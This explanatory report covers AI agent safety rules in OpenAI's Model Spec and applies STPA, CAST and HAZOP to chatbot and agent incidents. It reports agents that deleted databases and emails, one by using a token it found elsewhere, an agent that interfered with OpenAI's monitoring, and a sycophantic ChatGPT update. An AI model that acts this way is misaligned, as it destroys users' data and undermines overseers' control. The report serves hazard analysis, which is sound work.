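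Limiting an agent's permissions can't replace judgement, though. An agent needs to be able to remove emails to tidy an inbox, and to change files to fix a bug. Permissions are also often wider than anyone intended. Crane's company created the token to manage web domains and apparently didn't know that it could also delete a volume. A model that stuck to its task would have asked for help instead of using a token it found elsewhere.

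OpenAI's March 2026 account points out that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. A rule in the Spec can prohibit the model from using excessive access, but it can't remove that access.

### When the rules appeared

The overview of the February 2025 edition already described the hazard in its "clean up my desktop" example, but the direct instructions to the model, later in the document, did not include a rule on destructive actions.

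The closest instruction was never to overstep by pursuing goals that the user had not stated or implied. OpenAI's example was an assistant that messages a user's colleague on its own initiative. That rule doesn't quite fit the desktop case, where the user does ask for a clean-up but the assistant goes about it disastrously. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to respond to an unclear request with "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it could, and to ask questions as appropriate. That is good advice when someone pastes in an error message without comment, but a guess is much riskier when the model is about to delete something.

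That edition did have a detailed rule for one danger to agents, the instructions an attacker may hide in a web page or document. Like the early content rules, it covered cases involving a malicious person more fully than cases where everyone means well.

OpenAI added the missing rules on 12 September 2025. The table sets that date beside the launches of its main agents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
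| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI launches Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
| 12 February 2025 | The Spec's overview mentions the deleted desktop files |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI launches Codex, a coding agent that works in the cloud |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent; the Replit deletion happens at about the same time |
| 12 September 2025 | The Spec gains rules on the scope of autonomy and on side effects |

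The rules came nearly eight months after OpenAI's first agent of this kind and eight weeks after ChatGPT agent. In its release notes, OpenAI links them to "the release of ChatGPT Agent and related research" and does not mention an incident. That explanation is plausible, because eight weeks is a short time for a document that so many people review, and AI researchers had been writing about side effects for years.

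The Replit deletion is also poor evidence that OpenAI's missing rule hurt anyone. Replit's agent relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models, which OpenAI's Spec does not govern. OpenAI's agents also had safeguards before the Spec added the rule in September, since Operator already asked users to confirm significant steps such as placing an order.

By the time of the PocketOS deletion, however, Anthropic had already published a suitable rule. In its January 2026 constitution, it asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions and explains that pausing to ask a person is most worthwhile just before one. The model did not follow this rule, so adding more text would probably have achieved little.

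### What the two rules require

OpenAI's first rule requires a scope of autonomy, an understanding between the user and the model about which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, before the model books anything for a business trip to London, it proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a user has switched on automatic code changes.

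The model may not leave the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Agents it delegates work to have the same limits. Every scope needs an expiry time, when the model must stop until someone renews the scope.

OpenAI also wants scopes recorded in a semi-structured format, with fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce them. This could have prevented the inbox incident. Yue's instruction existed only as a sentence in a conversation, where a summary could omit it. If the software had stored "no deletion without approval" separately and checked every command against it, it could have blocked the deletions even if the agent forgot the instruction.

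The second rule, on side effects, applies to actions within the scope. Under it, the model considers whether an action is proportionate to the goal, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the result might be a bad surprise that calls for confirmation first. OpenAI describes this guidance as a decision rubric, in which the model balances these considerations against finishing the job quickly and well.

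### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose the manager of a dental clinic tells an agent, "Delete the old test patients from the booking system." She means the dummy records staff created while learning the software.

The first rule is that the agent's actions should be in proportion to its task. The agent needs to remove only some patient records, so it should not empty a whole table, tidy up the appointments too, or give itself administrator rights to work faster.

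Next it does a dry run, a search that lists what the command would delete without deleting it. The search finds 212 records with "test" in the name. Nine of them have appointments next month, and one of the nine belongs to a Ms Testa.

Then the agent looks for a way to make the action reversible. If the booking system can archive patient records, archiving gets them out of the manager's way as well as deletion would. If it can't, the agent can export the records and check that the copy opens. In a similar example from OpenAI, the model is asked to delete old promotional emails and offers to archive them instead.

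Finally, the agent should ask the manager to confirm only the nine records with appointments, in a single question. If it asked about each of the 212 records, the manager would soon be clicking "yes" without reading, a habit that OpenAI specifically warns against in its text. But without any confirmation, the agent would cancel Ms Testa's appointment.

Whether it should also ask about the other 203 depends on how easily it can undo a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the user did not intend the action, *L* the time needed to repair the damage and *c* the time it costs the user to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

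*p* > *c* / *L*

The Spec doesn't contain this formula, but the formula captures much of its reasoning. Suppose the manager needs one minute to answer a question. Restoring archived records takes ten minutes, so the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Re-entering permanently deleted records takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, so the threshold falls to about 0.04%. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, the agent can archive the 203 records without asking but should ask before permanently deleting them, so making an action reversible also reduces the number of questions the user has to answer.

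Afterwards, the agent should report that it archived 203 records and left nine alone, and explain how to restore any of the archived ones. Lemkin's agent failed at this stage as well as the earlier ones.

### The move from root to user level

In October 2025 both rules had root-level authority. The October 2026 edition made the side-effects rule a user-level default, so a user can now switch it off. Mowshowitz writes that the change makes him sad, but he reports that Claude Opus thinks it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

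One argument for the change is that the files belong to the clinic, and its manager may want the dummy records permanently deleted without copies or questions. If some of the records turn out to belong to real former patients, privacy law may even require permanent deletion, and keeping an archive would defeat the purpose. Also, OpenAI's root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, so a list of considerations to weigh against speed does not fit well among them.

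The main argument against it is that the person who overrides the rule may not be the one who suffers the loss. Developers can also override user-level defaults, so a company that sells a coding agent could switch off the caution to make its product seem faster, and its customers might not find out until something went wrong. Ms Testa isn't in the conversation, although the 2025 rule explicitly asked the model to minimise disruption to non-users.

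An override can also outlast the situation it was meant for. A manager who writes "stop asking me" while the agent is sorting duplicate records may not be thinking of the patient files it will reach an hour later.

The lower level seems right for a user's own files, because an adult can decide to take that risk. It is harder to defend when the irreversible damage is to other people, though the new text's general value of minimising harm still gives them some protection. A short root-level rule against causing irreversible harm to third parties without good reason would be clearer, and would still let the manager delete her dummy records.

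### Treating effects as real

The October 2026 edition keeps one part of the side-effects rule at root level, as a separate requirement. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. OpenAI had included nearly the same sentence in the October 2025 rule, the rest of which has since moved to a lower level.

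OpenAI's reason in 2025 was consistency. A test can't predict what a model will do in use if the model is careful only when it believes the stakes are real, or only when it believes someone is testing it.

The rule also protects against simple mistakes like the one in the PocketOS case, where the agent assumed it was working on a copy. Suppose the clinic's agent is 95% sure it is looking at a training version of the booking system, and there is a 1% chance that the manager did not intend the deletion. The chance of an unintended real loss is then 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. That is still above the 0.04% threshold for permanent deletion, so the agent should ask.

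The rule causes some unnecessary caution, because developers often run agents in disposable environments, where backups and confirmations waste time. Developers can avoid this by telling the model that the effects are not real, but that exception is hard to apply. An explicit instruction lifts the rule, but just describing the task as a simulation does not. A sentence such as "this is only a sandbox, so delete what you like" could count as either, and it could also be false.

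Mowshowitz has a different objection to the wording. He finds it odd to mention only side effects, since an action's direct effects must be real too, and would prefer the rule to cover all effects. OpenAI's 2025 list was broad enough to include deleting a file, so OpenAI probably meant something close to this. But a model might take "side effects" in its narrower, ordinary sense, and writing "all effects" instead would have no drawback.

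Under the new edition, agents also should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly, and they should support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down. OpenAI explained in its announcement that models which take "more consequential actions" need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz doubts that the new examples teach this judgement, because many have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in a difficult case.

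### From incident reports to rules

The public learned of the Replit, inbox and PocketOS incidents because the people affected wrote about them. A developer sees many more problems, including near misses in its own offices. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, sets out how to track, investigate and disclose such problems. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Some incidents concern oversight itself. Constantin mentions one that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which an agent interfered with the company's monitoring.

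OpenAI had already said that it changes the Spec partly in response to problems staff notice during development and testing. Written reports make that process more reliable, because an investigator has to establish what happened, and OpenAI can then check whether a rule covered it. When the reports are published, outsiders can make the same check and compare the date the company knew about a hazard with the date of the rule.

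The Spec of 29 October, which added guidance on oversight and indirect action, came six weeks after the framework. The incidents may well have influenced it, since OpenAI had known about them for up to six months. But the order of events doesn't prove this, and the company had other reasons to revise its rules for agents.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to disclose. Its focus on misalignment could also lead investigators to try to fix the model when changing something else would be easier. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a team looking for misalignment would find that the model had guessed, and might add a rule or train it further. Limiting the token's permissions and moving the backups would have protected the data even if the model had guessed wrong again.

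## Applying STPA to the chatbot incidents in retrospect

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a whole system, including its software, its operators and the organisation in charge. Many older methods concentrate on parts that might fail, but accidents also happen when every part does what its designers intended, as Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018).

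One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 was similar. The A/B test correctly measured which version users liked, and training raised the scores that OpenAI had chosen to raise.

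### The four steps

An analyst starts by listing losses, which are outcomes the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. The analyst then lists hazards, but only those over which the designers have some control. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards the city is not. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with at most seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them. An analyst would therefore write "ChatGPT endorses a user's harmful plan" rather than "ChatGPT behaves unsafely", which doesn't identify the behavior to prevent. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "ChatGPT must not endorse a user's harmful plan".

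Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions, and with what feedback. A controller can be a person, a committee or a program. Its actions depend on its picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The drawing alone can expose faults, such as when someone must make a decision without the necessary feedback, or when feedback goes to someone who has no power to act on it.

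The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not take it when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it is harmful, or takes it in the wrong amount or direction.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long. This applies only to actions that have a duration.

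Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but an analyst using them can still overlook an action or a situation. Each entry has to name the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because it can determine whether an action is safe. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes should engage after landing but not during take-off. At this stage the analyst ignores existing safeguards, since they might not work.

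Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. The controller may break down, follow a poor decision rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller or have the wrong picture of the situation. It may also choose the right action, which is then not carried out correctly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a lander to show how these causes connect. A touchdown signal arrives in mid-air, so the computer registers the lander as on the ground and switches off the thrusters. Writing scenarios is the least mechanical of the four steps, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal method, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

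### Two nested loops

The control structure below and the two analyses based on it are this report's own illustrations. They greatly simplify how OpenAI works.

In the outer loop, OpenAI controls the model by training it, writing its system prompt, and releasing or withdrawing versions. OpenAI's feedback consists of test scores, testers' comments, A/B results, and users' ratings. In the inner loop, the model influences the user through its replies and receives feedback through the user's messages. The model is part of both loops, much as an aircraft's automation takes commands from the pilots and sends commands to the brakes.

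In this analysis the model is the user's controller, although the user normally gives the instructions and the reverse would be more accurate for most tasks. Leveson and Thomas use "control" for any purposeful attempt to steer something towards a goal, and they stress that it does not imply obedience. OpenAI's Model Spec makes the model responsible for encouraging a suicidal user to seek help, so in that conversation the model is a controller, although a weak one. Leveson and Thomas also write that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much. If the analyst fails to identify a problem as a faulty action, it usually turns up later as faulty feedback.

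Even this rough drawing shows two gaps. OpenAI finds out whether users liked a reply but gets very little feedback about whether it helped them. Testers can report a worry but cannot stop a launch.

### The April 2025 release

Suppose an analyst at OpenAI had done this exercise on 23 April 2025, the day before the rollout. The analyst could have known about the untested rule against sycophancy, the new reward signal based on users' ratings, the research linking such ratings to agreement, the good A/B results and the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. OpenAI later wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". All of these facts were available at the time, though they are easier to pick out in hindsight.

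The losses might include a user's death, injury, or loss of a job, savings or a relationship. The relevant hazard is that ChatGPT endorses a false belief or harmful plan because the user seems to want it to. The table applies the four categories to OpenAI's decisions about the update.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | OpenAI withholds an update that would make the current model less sycophantic |
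| Taken when harmful | OpenAI approves the release while testers report odd behaviour and no sycophancy measure exists |
| Wrong time or order | OpenAI releases the update to everyone before it investigates the testers' reports |
| Stopped too soon | OpenAI ends the A/B test before slow harms, such as emotional reliance, can appear |

The last row covers the A/B test rather than the release approval because approval is a single decision with no duration. The top row shows that blocking an update can also be unsafe, since users keep the old model and its faults.

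The "taken when harmful" row best describes what happened. People in the release meeting could easily have checked whether testers had complained and whether a test existed. A stricter analyst might prefer "OpenAI approves an update that is more sycophantic than the current model", and treat the lack of a sycophancy measure as a cause. That version is tidier, but nobody in the meeting could have checked it without such a measure.

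Several causes could lead OpenAI to approve the release in that situation. Without feedback on sycophancy, good maths and coding scores make the model look simply better. OpenAI might also misread users' approval as evidence of benefit. Its decision rule might give numbers priority over testers' impressions, particularly if nobody has decided in advance how much those impressions should count.

Another cause lies between OpenAI's instruction and the model's behaviour. OpenAI may train the model to follow the rule against flattery while a different reward signal encourages flattery. Leveson and Thomas describe an equivalent problem in machinery, where a device receives conflicting commands and prioritises the wrong one. The team knew it was adding a signal, so an analyst could have asked before launch whether it conflicted with any rule in the Spec.

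This unsafe action implies a requirement that OpenAI must not release an update while testers' reports of odd behaviour remain unexplained and no test measures that behaviour. Taken literally, this could block every launch, because experienced testers nearly always notice something. A workable version would give a named person perhaps two days to turn the reports into a test and compare the old and new models. If the old model gave sycophantic answers to 10% of prompts and the new one to 20%, about 200 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

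Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, so the named person might have taken "slightly off" to mean those and written a test for them instead of for sycophancy. A second requirement would reduce this risk. Before each release, OpenAI should list the rules in the Spec that have no test and ask what would happen if the model broke them. That list would have included the rule against sycophancy whatever the testers reported.

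### A long conversation about suicide

A hypothetical student tells ChatGPT in October that he wants to die. Over the next two months he writes to it almost every day, mostly about homework and sometimes about how he feels. The loss to prevent is his death or injury, and the hazard is that ChatGPT keeps talking to a person at risk without trying to involve someone who can help. His depression is not a hazard in STPA, because OpenAI cannot control it.

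The control action here is directing the student to human help.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The model offers sympathy but never suggests that he talk to anyone |
| Taken when harmful | The model urges him to confide in a relative who is abusing him |
| Wrong time or order | The model suggests help only after it has answered a question about methods |
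| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model suggests help in October and never mentions it again, or it repeats the same helpline number until he stops reading it |

Testing with single prompts could catch the problem in the top row but neither of those in the bottom row. STPA requires analysts to consider the duration of every continuous action, so they would consider the problems in the bottom row even if nobody had ever seen such a conversation go wrong. This is probably the best argument for using STPA on chatbots.

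Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw that closely fits this case, in which a controller assumes that its earlier action worked. After giving the student a helpline number in October, the model may carry on as if he had called. It gets no feedback on whether he did unless he mentions it, so it would have to ask.

ChatGPT's picture of the student can also go out of date. He may write that he's fine now, change the subject to chemistry, or open a new conversation where ChatGPT's memory doesn't include what he wrote in October. If he later asks about methods "for a story", the model may treat him as a novelist. Its decision rule may also favour a pleasant conversation about homework over a difficult one about getting help.

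Sometimes the action fails even though the model does everything right. For example, the student might call the helpline and give up after 20 minutes on hold, or tell his father, who doesn't take him seriously.

The outer loop can fail too. OpenAI's moderation system may flag the student's messages without anyone having to respond, as the Raine family alleges happened with their son's messages. In the drawing, this would appear as feedback that leads to no controller.

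### From findings to rules, tests and monitors

For each of six of the findings, the table lists a rule for the model, a test to run before release and a monitor for real use. "None" marks the findings that no behavioural rule could fix.

| Finding | Rule | Test | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI approves an update despite testers' reports and without a sycophancy measure | None; the release procedure must hold the update | Compare both versions on prompts based on the reports | Sample replies after launch and count uncritical agreement |
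| User ratings outweigh the rule against flattery | None; OpenAI must limit the weight of ratings | Train versions with and without the new signal and compare them | Look for approval that rises while other quality scores fall |
| The model suggests help once and drops the subject | Return to the subject from time to time until the user reports contact with someone | Simulate several weeks of conversation with memory switched on | Count users at risk who have had no such suggestion for a week |
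| The model treats a change of subject or a fictional reason as the end of the danger | Keep refusing to discuss methods after any sign of suicidal intent | Put the fictional request 100 messages after the first sign | Search flagged accounts for information about methods |
| Flags lead to no response | None; a person needs the duty and authority to act | Send simulated cases through the live system | Measure the time from flag to response |
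| The student seeks help and doesn't get it | None; the model can suggest someone else but can't make them respond | Check that the helplines it recommends are working | Count users who report that a helpline failed them |

A team that examined only the Spec would have found at most two of these six problems. The other four concern OpenAI's procedures, its training or outside services. One of the two rules, "Return to the subject", prevents the model from stopping too soon, but a model can also apply it too often, so the test should also penalise bringing up helplines in every reply.

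The monitors would also reduce users' privacy. To count at-risk users to whom the chatbot has not recently suggested help, OpenAI would have to keep a record of who is at risk, which is among the most sensitive information a company could hold. OpenAI could limit the harm by deleting the record after a few weeks and not using it for advertising or training.

### CAST, the companion method for accidents

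Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) uses the same kind of control structure to investigate an accident that has already happened. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson contrasts it with the traditional account of an accident as a chain of failures, each leading directly to the next. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the investigator records each controller's unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the errors in the controller's picture of the situation.

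*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025) analyzes a health care case. A health system used a program to give patients risk scores and automatically enrolled those with the highest scores in a scheme for complex medical needs. Black patients in the scheme were much sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the program to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need, so their costs are misleadingly low.

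Walsh and colleagues investigated in five steps. They gathered the basic facts, drew the control structure, examined each controller's part in the loss, looked for flaws in the structure as a whole, and wrote recommendations. The engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context and lacked a better measure of need. The administrators approved a program whose workings they could not see. Neither group received feedback on how well the program worked in use. Doctors could have provided a check, but they trusted the program and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. One recommendation was to predict a different quantity, such as the number of a patient's active chronic conditions.

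OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data has much the same weakness, because it treats approval as a proxy for benefit, just as cost was used as a proxy for need. Users in the A/B test might have corrected the bias, but like the doctors, they shared it.

A CAST investigation of the April release would differ from the STPA above mainly in its evidence. The investigator would ask the people who approved the update what they had read, what they thought the testers meant and what would have happened if they had delayed. OpenAI's post-mortem covers part of this, but it does not explain why staff who had discussed sycophancy for a while had not produced a release test for it.

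Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, divides causes into three levels that help to locate this omission. The lowest level consists of events, such as a flattering reply. The middle level consists of the conditions that directly produced those events, such as the balance of reward signals. The top level consists of systemic causes, including production pressure, overconfidence and poor learning from earlier problems. OpenAI wrote mostly about the lower two levels, while newspaper reporting on its growth targets concerns the top one. Leveson argues that removing systemic causes improves safety most, because the same ones contribute to many different accidents.

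A proper CAST of the Raine case would require the complete conversations and OpenAI's internal records, so it would probably have to wait for the court proceedings.

### What published studies of AI have found

Researchers have begun to apply both methods to AI, but none of the studies described here treats the chatbot incidents.

Before turning to the hospital case, Walsh and colleagues reviewed 100 incidents from a public database and found that they involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, followed by losses of freedom and of income or benefits. This suggests that a developer could reuse a fairly short list of losses and hazards. However, the researchers included only tangible harms and near misses, so they would probably have excluded a case in which a user became dependent on a chatbot without physical or financial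 injury.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the study closest to the concerns of AI companies. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak secret code. It lists six losses and 18 hazards, then works out scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the security team notices an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants to finish urgent research and the team lacks the authority to insist. The April release was similar in that the company had commercial reasons to proceed and the worried testers had no power to stop the launch.

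Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the study offers only limited support, because it compared STPA with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario that was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Perhaps more importantly, AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

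Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analyzed a much more ordinary product, a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 groups with an interest in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

Hong and colleagues list upgrading the language model "without thorough analysis or confirmation" as an unsafe control action, which they attribute to data scientists relying too much on the new version's improvements. This closely resembles the April release, but the consequences they give are unstable operation and less satisfied users. A team that watched for falling satisfaction would have approved the April update, because users in the A/B test preferred it. The analyst therefore needs to connect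 the unsafe action to the right loss as well as identify it.

Automation also makes the result depend on the language model that does the work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models for STPA, then applied the tool to itself. They checked whether it would rediscover 21 principles for good analysis and eight for the safe operation of such tools. A pair of stronger models recovered 18 of the analysis principles and all eight of the safety principles, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three. These counts are approximate, because they come from a program that searched for characteristic wording, and its results agreed only modestly with a language model's judgments of the same texts.

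In tests on other systems, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An analyst would have had to notice the finding about the April release in a list of that length. Mylius suggests tracing every entry back to a loss and starting with the worst losses. This would have put the student's conversation near the top, but sycophancy might have ranked much lower, since flattery seemed more annoying than dangerous at the time. The handbook's instruction to assume worst-case conditions would help here, because in the worst case the user is about to stop taking medication and wants to hear that this is brave.

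The evidence that STPA prevents accidents is still fairly limited. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, but both writers helped to develop the method. Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific evaluations of the new tools were only beginning.

Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. According to the study, which Thomas co-wrote, an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a modest amount of work for a company of OpenAI's size, but five months is long compared with the time between its releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its post-mortem, about one every ten weeks. A new analysis for each update would be impractical, but Mylius argues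 that much of the work is reusable, and the two loops would barely change between updates. The analyst would mainly need to examine what was new, which in April 2025 included a reward signal based on users' approval.

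## Applying HAZOP to conversations and agent actions

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team starts with what each part of a system should do, rather than with the losses that people want to avoid, as in STPA. The team then asks how each part could do something else.

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. In 1963, three people at the British company ICI met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a phenol plant. They first looked for alternatives to the design and later asked what would happen if the plant departed from it. Engineers have since applied HAZOP to software, railways and medical devices.

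### The procedure

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the method as standard IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Under the standard, a team divides the system into parts and writes down what each part is meant to do, called its design intent. A part can be a piece of equipment, a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract. The team then chooses the part's important properties, such as temperature or flow, and applies a list of guide words to each property.

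The seven basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as" (something extra happens), "part of" (only some of the intention happens), "reverse" and "other than" (something completely different happens). Four more, "early", "late", "before" and "after", deal with timing and order.

Suppose a pipe should carry 50 litres of cooling water a minute to a reactor. For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the water. A pump might fail (the cause) and the reactor would overheat (the consequence). The plant has a temperature alarm (the safeguard), but nobody might hear it at night, so the team recommends a backup pump (the action). The team records this in a worksheet and moves on to "more flow". It can skip pairs that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", which the study leader usually removes in advance.

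### Choosing properties for a chatbot

For a chatbot, a part could be a single reply or a conversation that lasts months. Six useful properties are agreement, correction, warmth, conversation length, memory and referral to other people.

The behavioural specification supplies much of the design intent. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, for example, described how the model should handle agreement, correction and referral, but it had no section on users' attachment to the model. A team examining warmth would have had to write part of the design intent itself, and so would have found the missing rule before applying any guide words.

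"More agreement" is also harder to interpret than "more flow", because nobody can specify the right amount of agreement as a number, as engineers can with a flow rate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest that the idea of a deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough to define the intended behaviour. They think applying the idea to general-purpose AI needs more research.

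A team can partly solve this problem by writing intentions that it can check. "The model agrees the right amount" is too vague to check, but "the model's answer to a factual question does not depend on the user's opinion" gives the team a baseline it can check with a basic sycophancy test.

### A worksheet for conversations

The table below and the deletion example after it are this report's own illustrations. The safeguards are those of ChatGPT in April 2025.

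| Property and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, more | The model praises a bad plan (sycophancy) | Training rewards users' approval | The user carries out the plan | A rule, but no release test | Test answers with and without the user's opinion |
| Agreement, less | The model disputes a correct statement | Training against sycophancy goes too far | The user abandons a sound decision | A rule that facts should not depend on phrasing | Include users who are right in the test |
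| Correction, reverse | The model supplies evidence for a false belief | The model builds on its earlier replies | A delusion grows stronger | A rule on factual disagreements | Test conversations in which a delusion develops slowly |
| Referral, less | The model rarely suggests talking to anyone else | Users rate such suggestions poorly | The user becomes isolated | A default to encourage outside support | Count referrals over several simulated weeks |
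| Warmth, as well as | The model sympathises and also claims to love the user | It imitates romantic fiction | Emotional reliance | No section on attachment | Write a rule and a test |
| Length, more | The conversation runs to hundreds of messages | The user has nobody else to talk to | Safeguards weaken | Rules tested mostly in short exchanges | Put risky requests late in long conversations |
| Memory, other than | The model recalls facts about a different person | A family shares one account | The model reveals a secret | Separate accounts, if people use them | Don't raise sensitive memories unprompted |
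| Warmth, early | The model sympathises before the user has explained the problem | Many training examples open with sympathy | Mild irritation | The user can ask it to stop | None |

The memory row describes a hazard that was not part of any incident covered so far. If a woman uses the family's account to ask how to leave her violent husband, and he asks for help with the household budget a week later, the model might include the deposit on her new flat. Nobody has misused the model, and every fact it gives is correct. A tester could check for this by having two people with different secrets write from the same account.

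The last row is trivial, which is normal in a HAZOP. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) examines a robot that helps frail patients stand up. If the robot starts with its battery too low, it may stop halfway and the patient may fall. If the battery is full but the robot registers it as low, it doesn't start and the patient is merely confused. The analyst recorded both cases and recommended a change only for the dangerous one.

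The two rows on agreement show a practical advantage of guide words. A team that has just read about the April 2025 update will think of too much agreement, and may make the model argumentative while correcting that fault. With the guide word "less", the team also considers too little agreement at the same meeting.

### A deletion with the wrong target

A wedding photographer asks an agent to free up space by deleting the rejected pictures from the Okafor wedding, a finished job. The part under study is the deletion step. The design intent is that, after she approves, the agent permanently deletes every file in that job's "Rejects" folder and nothing else.

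The properties include the target, the number of files, the timing and the approval. In Guiochet's version of HAZOP, "other than" can mean that a message goes to the wrong object. For the photographer, it means that the agent deletes something other than the rejected pictures. In the worst case, it deletes the originals from a wedding whose album she has not yet made, and nobody can retake those pictures.

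The team now looks for ways in which this could happen and asks whether her approval would prevent it.

| Cause | Why her approval may not help | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Another wedding also has a folder called "Rejects" | She sees only the folder's name | Show the full location and a few of the pictures |
| The folder contains a shortcut to the originals | The list shows the shortcut but not where it leads | Never follow shortcuts when deleting |
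| The agent is working in the live archive but treats it as a copy | She assumes that she is approving a trial run | Check which archive is connected immediately before deleting |

The last cause resembles the PocketOS case, in which the agent guessed that its command would affect only a test system.

These actions could become rules for the model, but the team should also limit the damage if the model breaks them. The storage software could give the agent access only to the Okafor job, and could keep deleted files for 30 days. Keeping the files would delay freeing the space the photographer wanted. If she needs the space today, she could copy the files to another drive first.

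To test the step, the developer could build a dummy archive with two "Rejects" folders and a shortcut, run the agent repeatedly and count deletions outside the intended folder. But 300 runs without a mistake would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For irreplaceable pictures, the limits on access are therefore more reassuring than the test.

Other guide words reveal different faults in the same step. With "as well as", the agent deletes the right folder on her laptop, and a synchronisation service then deletes the online copy that she thought was a backup. "Before" might mean that the agent deletes the files before a backup finishes. "Reverse" might mean that it keeps the rejects and deletes her best work. Photographers often rate pictures with stars, and she may mark rejects with one star while the agent takes one star to mean first choice.

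### Comparison with STPA

HAZOP and STPA overlap a good deal. The HAZOP guide words "no", "early" and "late" correspond closely to STPA's categories of unsafe control actions, and an STPA analyst would probably also find a deletion with the wrong target.

HAZOP is probably easier to start with, because a team needs only a description of the intended behaviour and a list of guide words. Guiochet reports three robot projects in which one analyst did most of the work and experts checked it. Each analyst considered about 1,000 to 2,500 possible deviations in diagrams of the robot's tasks and messages, and identified 16 to 28 hazards. Each study took less than half a person-month. A chatbot's conversations are more varied than a robot's tasks, so a thorough study would probably take longer.

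HAZOP's main weakness is that it takes the design intent as given. Suppose a company intends its chatbot to be engaging, which it defines as users enjoying the conversation and returning the next day. A model that flatters a lonely man every evening meets that intent. But if he gets a quick answer and goes out to see a friend, the HAZOP team would record a deviation, "less length", and might recommend that the model ask more follow-up questions.

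The IEC puts verifying the design intent outside the scope of a HAZOP, although the study leader should make sure the intent is accurate and correct before the study proceeds. Engineers use the term "safety of the intended function" for the question of whether a system is safe when it works as designed. McDermid and colleagues write that the car industry had perhaps overlooked this question. An STPA analyst who starts from a loss, such as the end of a friendship, has a better chance of noticing that the goal itself is harmful.

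In April 2025, ChatGPT effectively had two design intents. OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the model not to flatter, while the A/B test counted approval and return visits as signs of success. A HAZOP would have classed flattery as a deviation if it took its design intent from the Spec rather than from the A/B measures. A team should therefore compare the written intention with the measures that decide whether a product ships, and treat any conflict as a finding.

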